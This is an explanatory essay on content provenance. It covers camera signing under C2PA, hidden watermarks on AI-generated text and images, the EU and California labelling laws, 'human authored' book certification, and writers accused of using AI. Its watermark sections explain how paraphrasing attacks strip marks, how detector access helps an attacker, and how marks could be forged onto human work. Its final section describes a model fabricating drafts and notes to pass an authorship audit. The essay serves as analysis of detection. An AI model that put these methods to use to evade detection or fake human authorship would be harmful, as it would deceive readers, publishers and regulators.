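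The conformance program has two levels. According to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, by the certificate company SSL.com, Level 2 requires stricter controls, including hardware protection for keys. This matters because a forger who copied a camera's private key could sign anything on a laptop. It would not have stopped Horshack, who got the camera itself to sign a false picture without copying the key.

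Other parts of the programme are more relevant to the Nikon problem. Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that applicants have to describe their protections against misuse, and the requirements also cover the security of the picture data before signing. A careful reviewer might have asked whether the Z6 III could import a raw file from elsewhere, but would have had to think of the multiple exposure menu, which Nikon's own engineers apparently overlooked.

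Apple (2026) took a different approach with the iPhone 18 Pro, announced in September 2026. Its main camera has a sensor that can "sign every pixel it sees". Sam Gregory explains the design in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). He has worked for over a decade on trustworthy cameras for human rights groups, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

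Each sensor generates its own key on the production line and never releases the private half. When the user chooses Reference mode, the sensor signs its raw data before the data leaves the chip, and the phone's security chip signs details such as zoom and exposure. The user can later send this "digital negative" to Apple's servers, which check the signatures, process the picture only enough to make it viewable, and add Apple's signature to the result. The user then has an ordinary photograph, which can be edited freely, and a fixed reference image to compare it with.

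Horshack's method should fail against Apple's design. The Z6 III signed a finished picture, after the camera had mixed in data from a memory card. Apple's sensor signs first, so a file added from a memory card would come too late for the sensor to sign it.

Apple's system also narrows down when a picture was taken. A C2PA timestamp proves only that the picture existed by a certain moment. Apple's signed data adds a time before which the sensor could not have taken it. If that time is 14:02 and the timestamp is 14:09, the sensor took the picture within those seven minutes. This would stop someone from passing off a picture of last year's flood as today's, which a timestamp alone can't do.

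### Photographing a screen

A forger can display an AI-generated picture on a good monitor and photograph it without tampering with the camera's software. The camera captured that light at that time, so every signature is correct. Moving the signature into the sensor doesn't help. Apple's servers run a private AI model that checks whether the raw data has the physical characteristics of an Apple sensor, but Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether the model also looks for photographed screens. Software developers raised the same objection after the launch, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

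Heise's column argues that photographing a screen is not enough to deceive people, because a credential can also show who took the picture, where and when. A picture of the US president that an unknown man took from his monitor in a small German town would have little credibility. The argument is fair for a photographer who is known to a large news agency and has a reputation to lose. But viewers are then relying on the photographer's name, as buyers relied on Knoedler's, and that doesn't help them judge a picture from an unknown bystander.

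Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to detect a photographed screen by using depth data that the camera records at the moment of exposure to tell whether the subject was three-dimensional. Stout adds that the system may be unable to decide in some conditions.

Heise mentions that cameras can get depth information from their autofocus, and a rough calculation shows when that would fail. Autofocus compares the views through two halves of the lens. Two objects at distances z₁ and z₂ appear shifted relative to each other by about

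shift = b × f × (1/z₁ − 1/z₂)

where b is the distance between the centres of the two halves and f is the focal length of the lens. For a 50 mm lens with a wide opening, b is about 10 mm. Two people standing 2 and 3 metres away are then shifted by 0.083 mm, or about 17 pixels on a sensor whose pixels are 0.005 mm wide. That is easy to detect, and a flat screen facing the camera would show no such shift. But two buildings 200 and 300 metres away are shifted by only a sixth of a pixel. On this measure a real skyline looks about as flat as a picture of one.

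The focusing distance would help with the skyline, because a monitor is usually close to the camera, but a forger could instead project the picture onto a distant wall. Genuine photographs of flat subjects, such as a journalist's picture of a leaked letter or a mural, will also look like photographed screens.

A depth check therefore gives useful evidence for a portrait or a street scene, and much weaker evidence for a landscape or a document. It also can't detect staging, because actors in uniform on a real street are three-dimensional. Sony states that its reports verify how a photograph was made, not whether a claim about what it shows is true.

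### When the credential is missing

The easiest attack is to remove the credential, which a forger can do by taking a screenshot. Honest people also lose credentials, because social media platforms and other services routinely strip or corrupt them when they resize a picture for display, as C2PA acknowledges.

A missing credential is stronger evidence that a photograph is fake when more real photographs have credentials. Suppose 1,000 news pictures are circulating, 100 of them are fake, and none of the fakes has a credential. If 5% of the 900 real pictures still have theirs, 855 do not, and a picture without a credential has a 100 in 955 chance of being fake. That is 10.5%, barely more than the 10% chance for any picture in the group. If 95% of the real pictures kept their credentials, only 45 would lack one, and the chance would rise to 100 in 145, or 69%. A missing hallmark on gold in India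 is hard to interpret for the same reason.

C2PA addresses this by keeping a copy of the credential in an online store, which the picture can be traced back to through a watermark or a fingerprint. The watermark here is an invisible identifier in the picture itself, and the fingerprint is a value that software calculates from the picture's general appearance. Unlike a hash, both are designed to survive resizing.

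That tolerance makes transferred marks possible again. A hash can't match a different picture, but a fingerprint can match a near duplicate, and a forger might copy a watermark from a real photograph into a fake. In either case, the verifier would retrieve a genuine credential for the wrong picture. C2PA recommends that a person review any match made by fingerprint, much as Indian inspectors compare a ring with its photograph in the register. The review works best if the stored credential includes a small copy of the original, because the store doesn't hold the pictures themselves.

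Sony lets photographers share a web report on a picture by posting a link beside it. The link survives even if a platform strips the embedded data from the file. But anyone can paste the link next to a different picture, so viewers again have to check that the report matches the picture.

Nikon has worked with the news agency Agence France-Presse since January 2024 on a watermark built into the camera's software, according to Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. The watermark would have helped to trace pictures that had lost their credentials, but a camera that signed Horshack's image of a pug might also have added the watermark to it.

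### Which cameras have it

In February 2026, C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live uses of Content Credentials. Its 2025 paper described the coalition as an effort of over 300 organizations, institutions and individuals. The larger figure includes affiliates, so the difference between the two doesn't show how much membership grew. Neither figure measures how many photographs have a credential when people see them.

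Among phones, Google's Pixel camera uses the C2PA standard, while Apple has built its own system. Verifiers may therefore have to support two kinds of proof. Apple's Reference mode is also optional, so most iPhone pictures will probably have no reference image.

Sony has supplied its camera signing system to news organizations since 2023, and on 2 December 2026 opened it to individual photographers with any of ten compatible models. Several Leica models can sign pictures, and Canon has supplied newsrooms with a signing system since May 2026. Fujifilm and Panasonic support the standard but have not released anything that uses it. Stout's list suggests that signing is still mainly a tool for the press, except at Leica and now Sony.

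### Privacy

A credential that proves where a picture came from can endanger the person who took it. Someone who films police violence may want the world to believe the footage without the police learning who filmed it. Gregory's organization, WITNESS, trains and supports people in that position, and he worked on C2PA's assessment of the harms its standard might cause. He has long argued that people should be able to trust an image without knowing who took it.

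C2PA replies that the system is optional, and that the compulsory statements cover only the actions and the binding to the file. Sony lets its users choose what a report reveals, though some items are required. But a certificate can identify someone even without a name. If each camera has its own certificate, anyone can see that the same camera took two pictures, and if the photographer published one under her name, the other can be linked to her.

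Apple avoids this by putting the same signature on every reference image. It also does not need the user's location to verify a picture. Gregory credits the company for this, but the developers quoted by InfoQ object that the anonymity depends on Apple's cloud, because its servers receive the individual sensor's signature before replacing it with the common one.

Revocation makes this harder to resolve. If one sensor produces suspicious pictures, Apple can revoke all the images from it. To do that, Apple presumably has to keep some link between each sensor and its images, even if outsiders can't see it. Without that link, Apple would be in Nikon's position and would have to withdraw everybody's proof to cancel one forger's. An issuer can make the link hard to abuse, for example by encrypting it, but needs it to cancel only one camera's pictures.

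The reply that signing is optional will also weaken as more people sign. If 95% of real photographs had a credential, viewers would have good reason to doubt a picture from a witness who had turned signing off to stay safe. Cost may also leave some real photographs unsigned and open to the same doubt. Sony charges $24.99 a year for the licence that lets a camera sign, and after the first month its free plan includes only one credit a month for issuing reports. A news agency can easily afford this, but a freelancer or a bystander may decide not to pay.

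## Watermarks on AI output

A bystander who can't afford a signing camera, or who leaves signing off to stay safe, would be under less suspicion if AI companies marked machine-made pictures and left human work unmarked. Several companies now do this with watermarks, hidden statistical signals that their systems put into text, images, sound and video. If a verifier finds a company's signal, that company's system was probably involved. The absence of a signal is much harder to interpret.

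Silversmiths faked hallmarks because buyers paid more for marked silver. By contrast, a mark showing that AI made a work tends to make it less appealing. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) cites a POLITICO report in which a Cambridge researcher points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. Attackers therefore usually try to remove the mark, much as Paul de Lamerie sold silver unmarked to avoid the duty that came with a hallmark. Forging the mark makes sense only for someone who wants to discredit human work.

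### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes software that uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" share, γ, and a "red" remainder, then raises the odds of the green tokens. The division changes with every token, so the same token may be green after one word and red after another, and a reader notices nothing odd.

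A detector with the key can recreate each division and count the green tokens without running the model. It then calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens and G the number of green ones. A writer who knows nothing of the lists would use about γT green tokens by chance. The square root is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around that number.

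If γ is 0.25 and a text has 200 words, counting each word as one token, chance alone would give about 50 green words, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the model's text has 90, z is about 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which human writing should exceed only about 3 times in 100,000. In this example, a text needs 75 green words to reach that threshold.

If somebody then rewords the text, each new word has only a 25% chance of being green. It also changes the green list for the next word, so that word has a 25% chance too. Changing 50 scattered words therefore affects 100 of the 200. About 25 of those 100 will be green, along with about 45 of the other 100, for a total of about 70. That gives a z-score of about 3.3, below the threshold.

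Rewording a quarter of the words weakens the evidence as much as cutting the text to a quarter of its length, since a 50-word passage with the original share of green words also scores 3.3. Longer texts can be edited more and still be detected. A 300-word text reworded in the same proportion would have 105 green words and a z of 4.0. The detector could catch the 200-word text if its threshold were lowered to 3.2, but it would then wrongly flag about 69 human texts per 100,000 instead of 3.

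The watermark works only where the model has a choice of words. After "Barack" it will nearly always write "Obama", whether or not the watermark favours that word. In a test by Kirchenbauer and colleagues on about 500 passages of 200 tokens, with the watermark favouring half the vocabulary at each step, the detector caught 98.4%. Most of the passages it missed left little choice of words, typically because the model had memorised the text. Computer code also leaves little choice, because changing one term may break the program.

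Anthropic began watermarking text from its Claude models in August 2026, using a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when several words would do equally well, a model normally picks one with a random number. The watermark instead derives that number from a key and the preceding words, so it should not favour any word overall. When Google DeepMind tested its method on some Gemini users, their ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked text showed no statistically significant difference.

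### Marks in pictures

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's image watermark, SynthID, which uses two neural networks. The encoder adds a faint pattern to an image, and the decoder looks for it. Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use it with any image model. By October 2025, SynthID had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

The watermark has to survive ordinary edits, so Gowal and colleagues tested it against 30 common changes, including cropping, rotation, compression and filters. To compare it with rival systems, they set each detector to flag 1 unmarked picture in 1,000. At that setting, a platform checking a million genuine photographs would wrongly flag about 1,000. Gowal and colleagues recommend letting a detector give no result in doubtful cases.

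The pattern can also carry a message. The version Google offers to partners fits 136 bits into a 512-by-512-pixel image, enough to record whose system produced the image.

A company can improve its decoder at any time, but it can't change the mark in a picture it has already released. If attackers find a weakness in the encoder, that weakness remains in every picture it has marked. In the art trade, examiners had the advantage because their methods could improve over time, while van Meegeren could not remove the Bakelite from paintings he had sold.

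### Removing a watermark

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of watermark. A weak one resists only a specified set of changes, such as light editing. An attacker with limited computing power cannot remove a strong one without ruining the quality of the output. They proved that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible even if the attacker does not have the key.

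The argument in "Watermarks in the Sand" starts from the fact that most prompts have many good answers, only a small part of which are watermarked. A student who wants to hide his use of AI doesn't have to keep the essay's meaning. He only needs another essay that would get the same grade. The argument assumes that he can judge whether a version is still good enough, and that he can make small random changes that often preserve quality and eventually lead to a more or less random good answer. That answer is unlikely to have the watermark.

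Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text watermarks, including the green-list scheme. It lowered the average z-scores from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the original texts by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Those quality scores cover only the texts on which the attack succeeded.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, disputed both assumptions. They altered texts up to 1,000 times, then asked language models which of two starting texts each result came from. The models got all 4,555 cases right, though the hardest few needed a stronger model, so the altered texts had not become random good answers. The quality judges were also unreliable. The best scored 77.4% against human opinions, on a measure that combines missed faults and false alarms.

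In the paper's own tests, the attacks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time on average. Ten volunteers compared a sample of the results with the originals and found that many were worse, which lowered the estimated success rate to 10.5%.

The first finding is weaker evidence than it looks. A text can keep its subject and plot, and so remain traceable, after its watermark has gone. Complete randomness would guarantee removal, but an attacker may not need it. The 10.5% averages good and bad attacks on three watermarks, and a real attacker would pick a good one. After the quality review, the best attack on each watermark succeeded about 18%, 23% and 49% of the time. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the text still scored higher than about 98% of unmarked texts. A detector that flags a text only when z is above 4 would miss more of the altered texts. Zhang and colleagues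 predicted that the quality judges would improve as models did, so figures from early 2025 probably understate what attackers can do now.

*Disappearing Ink* (2025) objects that the perfect quality judge in the proof cannot exist for code, because no general method can check whether an arbitrary program does exactly what a prompt asked. This is correct, but an attacker with one short program can usually check it by running it on some examples.

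Defenders have made progress. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) proves that an image watermark can resist removal by a limited class of attacker, even one who can submit batches of altered images to the detector. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, which assumes an attacker with fewer restrictions.

For now, a watermark stops people who copy and paste, and others need some effort to remove it. In the experiments of Harel-Canada and colleagues, the slowest attack took 213 seconds a step, or nearly six hours for 100 steps. Anthropic says that a complete rewrite will remove its mark, and that it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point if a person did the rewriting, but a text rewritten by another model still has no human author.

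### Putting the mark on human work

To discredit a genuine photograph or document, a forger has to make the detector flag it as AI output. With a green-list watermark, anyone who had the key could do this easily, because the key that lets them count green words also lets them choose those words. Companies therefore keep their keys secret, and Gowal and colleagues list attempts to extract such secrets among the attacks a system must withstand.

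Copying the pattern from a marked picture to an unmarked one would produce a transferred mark. To prevent this, Gowal and colleagues trained their encoder to make each pattern depend on the picture, so that it is less likely to work on another. They also suggest that a company could store a fingerprint of every picture it generates and accept a watermark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint. But storage is expensive, and the risk of a false match grows with the collection, so a company might eventually have to delete its fingerprints.

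A watermark that anyone could check without asking the company would be more useful but harder to make safe. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) defines such a watermark as secure if a forger with the public key and any number of marked items has almost no chance of producing a new item that passes, other than a permitted alteration of one he was given. The paper proves that such watermarks exist if certain components do, including a summary of the content that stays the same under every permitted change. Content Credentials don't need such a summary, because any unrecorded edit is meant to break them.

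Human work can also end up watermarked without any forgery. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own press releases could add an AI signature to them. The risk depends on how many words the model chooses. Suppose a person writes 200 words and a model with the green-list watermark corrects 20 of them. Even if all 20 replacements are green, the text will have about 65 green words and a z of 2.4, well below the threshold. If the model translates the text instead, it chooses every word, so the translation will carry the full watermark even though a person wrote the original.

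Anthropic accordingly says that a watermark shows only that Claude was likely involved at some point, and can't distinguish writing from heavy editing.

### Who can check

Most readers can't test a text for Claude's watermark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, and to some businesses. Restricting access can make a watermark harder to remove. In experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, the average removal rate before quality review was 26.1%, but it would have been 36.4% if the attacker could have watched the detector's score and stopped at the best moment.

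Each company also has its own key, so a publisher would have to run a text through every company's detector. If 20 detectors each wrongly flagged 3 human texts in 100,000, together they would wrongly flag about 6 in 10,000.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is watermarking its output. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to find Claude's watermark without the key by repeatedly asking the models to copy some digits and then choose one of four words, usually fruits. A keyed watermark should tilt that choice depending on the preceding digits. Ten versions of a published test of this kind found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

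In a redesigned test, the chance of Fable's preferred word varied by 57 percentage points depending on the digits, against 7 and 12 points for two Claude models then thought to be unmarked. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were concentrated on certain digits, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand. After Anthropic listed those two Claude models as marked, one of them showed a shift of the same size and pattern with no refusals, which favours a watermark. However, an unmarked model from another company showed an equally large shift. Desyatirikov concludes that failing to find a watermark this way doesn't prove there isn't one.

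### What a missing mark is worth

The probability that an unmarked item is human work depends on how much of what circulates is AI-made and how much of that still has a detectable mark. By Bayes' rule, if no human work is marked,

P(human, given no mark) = h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − k))

where h is the share of all items that people made and k the share of AI items that keep a mark.

If half of 1,000 items are AI-made and 60% of the AI items keep their mark, 500 human items and 200 AI items are unmarked, so an unmarked item is human with probability 500/700, or 0.71. If 80% of the items are AI-made instead, 200 human items and 320 AI items are unmarked, and the probability is only 0.38. In both cases a missing mark multiplies the odds of human origin by 2.5, but the odds start much lower in the second.

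Open-weight models lower k because anyone can download one and run it on their own computer with software that applies no watermark. If 30% of AI items come from unmarked open-weight models and 60% of the others keep their marks, as in the table, k falls to 42%. All the table's figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true shares.

| AI-made share of all items | Every AI system applies a mark | 30% of AI items come from unmarked models |
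|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Better watermarks would help only up to a point. If companies made their marks impossible to remove but 30% of AI items still came from models that don't add marks, k would be 70%, and the figures would be 0.77 and 0.45.

These calculations use the same k for everyone, but a person who intends to deceive will pick an unmarked model or remove the mark. Suppose a competition for human writers receives equal numbers of human and AI entries, and only 5% of the AI entries still have a mark. An unmarked entry is then human with probability 0.51, compared with 0.50 before the check. Detectors that look for phrasing typical of AI don't depend on a mark, but they also make errors.

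### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets different duties for providers and users of generative AI. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, providers must mark the output in a form that machines can detect, and the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". Users must label deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Separate rules cover text that a human has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for.

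These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, though providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking. On 10 June, the Commission published a code of practice on how to comply. The code is voluntary, but the law firm Reed Smith reports that it is now formally recognised as adequate, and Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed it by August, according to Anthropic.

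The drafters allowed for short texts, because a detector has little to count in them. Uuk reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told Euractiv they had set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Many social media posts, product reviews and emails are shorter than that.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It covers images, video and audio but not text, as TechInformed explains. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique number. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, where technically feasible. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

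Legislators rewrote parts of the act eight weeks later. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new law, SB 1000, which took effect immediately on 30 September. The act had applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, and SB 1000 removed that limit. Providers must offer the public a free tool for checking whether their own system created or altered a file. They may restrict access to prevent malicious use, which helps protect against attackers who would use the tool to test whether they have removed a watermark. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label.

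California has also begun to regulate open-weight models. From 1 January 2027, hosting platforms may not knowingly offer a generative AI system that doesn't place the required disclosures, according to CalMatters. The National Law Review describes these platforms as sites where Californians can download a model's weights or source code. The rule could reduce the supply of unmarked image models, but it won't affect copies people already have. It presumably doesn't cover text-only models either, since the disclosure duty excludes text.

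### What compliance shows

If a company complies, its systems mark what they produce, but the mark may be gone by the time a verifier sees the work. Anthropic warns that six of its older models may not reliably mark text in the first place when a customer changes certain settings. Regulators can test a company's output if they have its detector, but Desyatirikov's results suggest that the public will mostly have to trust the company's claim that its output is marked.

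A detected mark also doesn't make a work false or dishonest. A marked translation of a witness statement may be accurate in every detail, and a marked illustration may accompany a true story. The law doesn't require everyone to disclose AI use either. The European duty to label AI-generated text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so a publisher who sold a machine-written novel as human work would probably not breach it, though other laws against deceiving buyers might apply.

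## "Human-made" labels for books, art and music

With no general legal duty to disclose AI use, some writers and publishers have begun to certify that a person wrote their books. By March 2026 BBC News had counted at least eight groups competing to establish a label of this kind, according to Tidy, in *Is this product 'human-made'?*

The simplest labels are badges that anyone can download, free or for a fee, with little or no checking, such as those of no-ai-icon.com, ai-free.io and Not By AI. Others, such as aifreecert, charge for an inspection by analysts who use detection software. The producers of the film *Heretic* (2024) wrote in its credits that they had used no generative AI, and a film distributor has since put a similar stamp on a poster. Proudly Human, an Australian company that audits books, plans to move into music, photography, film and animation.

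Most of the labels in use are on books. Faber and Faber prints "Human Written" on some of its titles, including Sarah Hall's novel *Helm*, but hasn't explained what the phrase covers or whether anyone checks it. Two other schemes have published their rules. One relies on the author's signed promise, and the other examines how the book was written.

### A signed promise

The Authors Guild, the main American writers' organisation, launched its "Human Authored" mark for members in January 2025. In March 2026 the Guild opened the mark to anyone whose books are published in the United States (Publishers Weekly, 2026). The text must be "fully authored by one or more human beings", according to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*. AI may generate or change only a trivial amount, for example through a spelling checker.

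Authors have to prove who they are but don't have to provide evidence of how the book was written. Members take part for free, while others pay $10 a title and show identity documents to an outside verification firm. Each author signs an agreement that the text meets the definition, and can register up to ten titles a year without special permission. Each title gets a number in a public register. The Guild doesn't examine manuscripts because it knows of no reliable test for AI text.

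An author who puts the mark on a machine-written book breaks the licence and infringes the Guild's trademark, and may also have defrauded buyers. There is no fixed penalty, but the Guild warns of "significant damages".

By March 2026 more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, an average of under two each. There is no sign yet of people using the full allowance to register machine-written books in bulk, though the average could hide a few who do. Britain's Society of Authors launched a sister scheme that month, which had over 1,400 authors and more than 2,000 books by September (Dillon 2026, *Human Authored*). The Writers' Union of Canada followed in November.

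Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, told Publishers Weekly she thinks the fee and paperwork are enough to deter cheats, because scammers seldom go to much trouble. Suppose the mark adds $50 to what a machine-written book earns. With a $10 fee and a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $20,000 in damages, the expected cost of lying is $30, so lying is profitable. If the chance were 1 in 400, the expected cost would be $60 and lying would lose money. The Guild has no equivalent of an assay, so the chance of getting caught depends on somebody informing or the cheat making a mistake.

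The Guild replies that publishing already relies on signed promises. Every author who sells a book warrants that it is original, and no publisher checks before signing. This is true, but a publisher usually edits the book, knows the author and can stop paying her. The Guild has much less contact with a stranger who self-publishes. Its identity check does help, because someone caught cheating can't easily register again under another name.

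### An audit paid for by the publisher

Books By People, a British company founded in 2025, certifies titles for publishers and calls them "organic literature". The company's definition, quoted in Rare Book Monthly, says that "structure, voice and character development originate from the author". AI may help with spelling or formatting but may not generate or rewrite "meaningful content".

The publisher first answers a questionnaire about its practices. Books By People then reviews each title using accounts of how the author created it, the manuscript's history and "signature analysis", which its website doesn't explain. Esme Dennys, a co-founder, told Publishers Weekly (2025) that the company had rejected automated detection software as too easy to deceive and too prone to mistakes. Tidy reports that the company also periodically checks samples of books for AI writing.

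Fees depend on the publisher's turnover and number of titles, and publishers have to ask for a price. In its account of the process, the company does not mention a penalty for false answers or say how many books it has certified. It put its first stamp on Gonzalo C. Garcia's novel *Telenovela* in November 2025, and by March 2026 it had signed up five publishers.

The company's fee rises with the number of titles, so it earns more when it certifies more. Assay offices also charge the firms whose goods they test, but Parliament made the Goldsmiths' Company liable for bad silver that it passed. A book certifier risks only its reputation unless its contracts make it liable for mistakes.

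Proudly Human's auditors check a book at every stage of publication, including any changes made between the manuscript and the ebook. This guards against a publisher certifying one text and selling another, which would be like moving a hallmark from one object to another.

### Five hard cases

The two definitions agree on the easy cases and differ on the others. Some entries for Books By People are inferred from its one-sentence definition.

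| Case | Authors Guild | Books By People |
|---|---|---|
| AI corrects the spelling | Passes | Passes |
| AI helps with research | Passes if none of its text enters the book | Unclear, since the definition allows only spelling and formatting |
| A person writes up an AI outline | A rough outline passes, but a detailed one breaks the spirit of the rules | Fails if the outline supplies the structure |
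| AI translates a human novel | The original can have the mark but the translation can't | The translation fails, since AI rewrote the text |
| A person copies out AI text | Fails | Fails |

AI outlines have caused the Guild the most trouble. Its terms used to allow the use of AI for brainstorming or outlining. Authors complained that a detailed AI outline could replace much of a writer's creative work, and the Guild removed both words, as it explains in *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*. The definition still covers only the text, though. If a chatbot plans every scene of a thriller and a novelist turns the plan into her own sentences, she can truthfully certify that the book meets the definition, even though a book with an AI-made plot falls outside the spirit of the mark under the Guild's guidance.

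An author who doesn't qualify for one national label might qualify for another. The Canadian scheme allows AI for "assistive" uses such as research and outlining, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). The British declaration permitted brainstorming at its launch, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*. The three national schemes share a name, so a reader can't tell from the name on a cover which uses of AI the author was allowed.

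Authortegrity, a scheme described in Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, planned to set its threshold at 50% human-created content. But there is no agreed way to measure the human share of a novel if, for example, the author wrote the dialogue, a model suggested the ending, and both worked on the descriptions.

Editing raises a different difficulty, which the Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* discusses. The publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition of Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl* after allegations that AI had written it. Ballard denied using AI but said that someone she hired to edit the book had used it. Under the Guild's rules, a book doesn't qualify if AI has rewritten full sentences, whoever asked for the changes. An author who didn't know that an editor had used AI could therefore sign the promise honestly even though the book broke the rules.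 The rules require all co-authors to sign, but not freelance editors.

Some people have concluded that a yes-or-no label can't work. The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni told the BBC that AI use is a spectrum and needs a more comprehensive system. *#HumanMade*, from the newsletter thecreativefarm, proposes a "hallmark for human creativity" with separate tiers for human work, hybrid work whose author discloses the AI's part, and wholly AI-made work. According to Entangled Text, Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires disclosure.

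### Accused authors

In 2026 several writers had to prove that they had written their own work. Their cases show what evidence an honest author can usually produce and how differently people treat that evidence.

Jamir Nazir of Trinidad won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize in May with "The Serpent in the Grove". Readers thought the prose resembled AI writing, and the detection program Pangram scored it 100% AI-generated. The Commonwealth Foundation reviewed the regional winners' drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines, and concluded that none had used AI. Nazir then won the overall prize from 7,806 entries (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026). The magazine *Granta*, which had published the winners since 2012, ended its partnership with the prize.

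In October an article in *The Atlantic* alleged that AI might have written "The Blue Fighter", the Caine Prize winner by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza. The Caine Prize interviewed him, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of four Word drafts, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The review found no evidence of generative AI, and the award stood (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*). From 2027, publishers will have to sign an AI declaration for each story they submit, and shortlisted writers will have to sign one too.

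Similar evidence did not clear two novelists of suspicion. Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Dallas, had sold his first two crime novels to an imprint of Macmillan for a reported $2.4 million after fourteen publishers bid. He offered time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages. According to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), his agents still withdrew the book in July because they could no longer substantiate what he had told them. They also indicated that parts of his account had changed. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens gave her agent eleven drafts of *Wild Horse Country* and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. The agent still wrote to colleagues that there was "a significant question-mark over the novel", in a letter that Kathleen Schmidt reposted. O'Connor Mertens denies using AI, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write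 book*.

The difference probably depended more on who was deciding than on the quality of the drafts. The prize reviewers looked for evidence of AI, found none and let the award stand. An agent selling a novel has to assure a buyer that a person wrote it, so an unresolved doubt counts against the author. The buyer also has a legal reason to care, because American copyright doesn't protect machine-generated text.

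On 21 October the Quebec publisher Boréal announced that it had found traces of AI in the metadata of working files for Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir*, and it broke with him (Fabris 2026, *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman*). The traces don't yet show exactly what the AI did (Legouge 2026, *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score*). Whether the novel meets the Guild's definition would depend on this, since the definition allows AI to correct commas but not to write a chapter.

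None of these disputes ended with a confession like van Meegeren's or a test that both sides accepted. The decisions settled who kept a prize or a contract, but they don't show how often such reviews reach the right answer.

### What a model could also produce

Most of the evidence in these cases is text, which language models are good at producing. Someone who gets a finished story from a chatbot can also ask it for progressively rougher drafts and the notes that supposedly came first. Eleven drafts would take a few minutes. The "creation accounts" that Books By People collects are even easier to generate.

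Dates add some protection, depending on who recorded them. A writer's own computer dates files by its clock, which the owner can change. An online word processor keeps the history of changes on its own servers, so a cheat has to spread the work over real weeks, though an AI agent that can operate a word processor could do that.

A keystroke record can't rule out that someone copied a model's text. At 40 words a minute, retyping a 90,000-word novel takes about 38 hours, which is little work if the book might sell for $2.4 million. Composing usually leaves more traces than copying, such as long pauses, abandoned sentences and moved paragraphs. But a patient copyist could imitate these by typing out the model's drafts in order and making the changes between them by hand.

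The 27 hours in Kundizeza's case support his claim, because copying out a 5,000-word story would take about two hours. But Word's editing timer also counts time when a document is open and nobody is typing. If the investigator relied on that timer, this may be why the prize's organisers wrote "up to" 27 hours.

An interviewer can ask why a character changed between drafts, or what the author cut. Somebody who didn't write the book can prepare by studying it, and on a video call could have a model suggest answers. Honest authors forget things and contradict themselves, so a changed account, like Falade's, isn't proof of cheating.

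Supervised writing is harder to fake, provided the writer has no phone or computer. Van Meegeren painted one more "Vermeer" under guard, and a novelist could write a chapter in a locked room. If the chapter were far worse than her book, the auditor would have good reason to doubt that she wrote the book. If it were just as good, it would show only that she could have written the book herself, because capable writers use AI too. A band can similarly prove under supervision that it can play a song, but not that it wrote the song.

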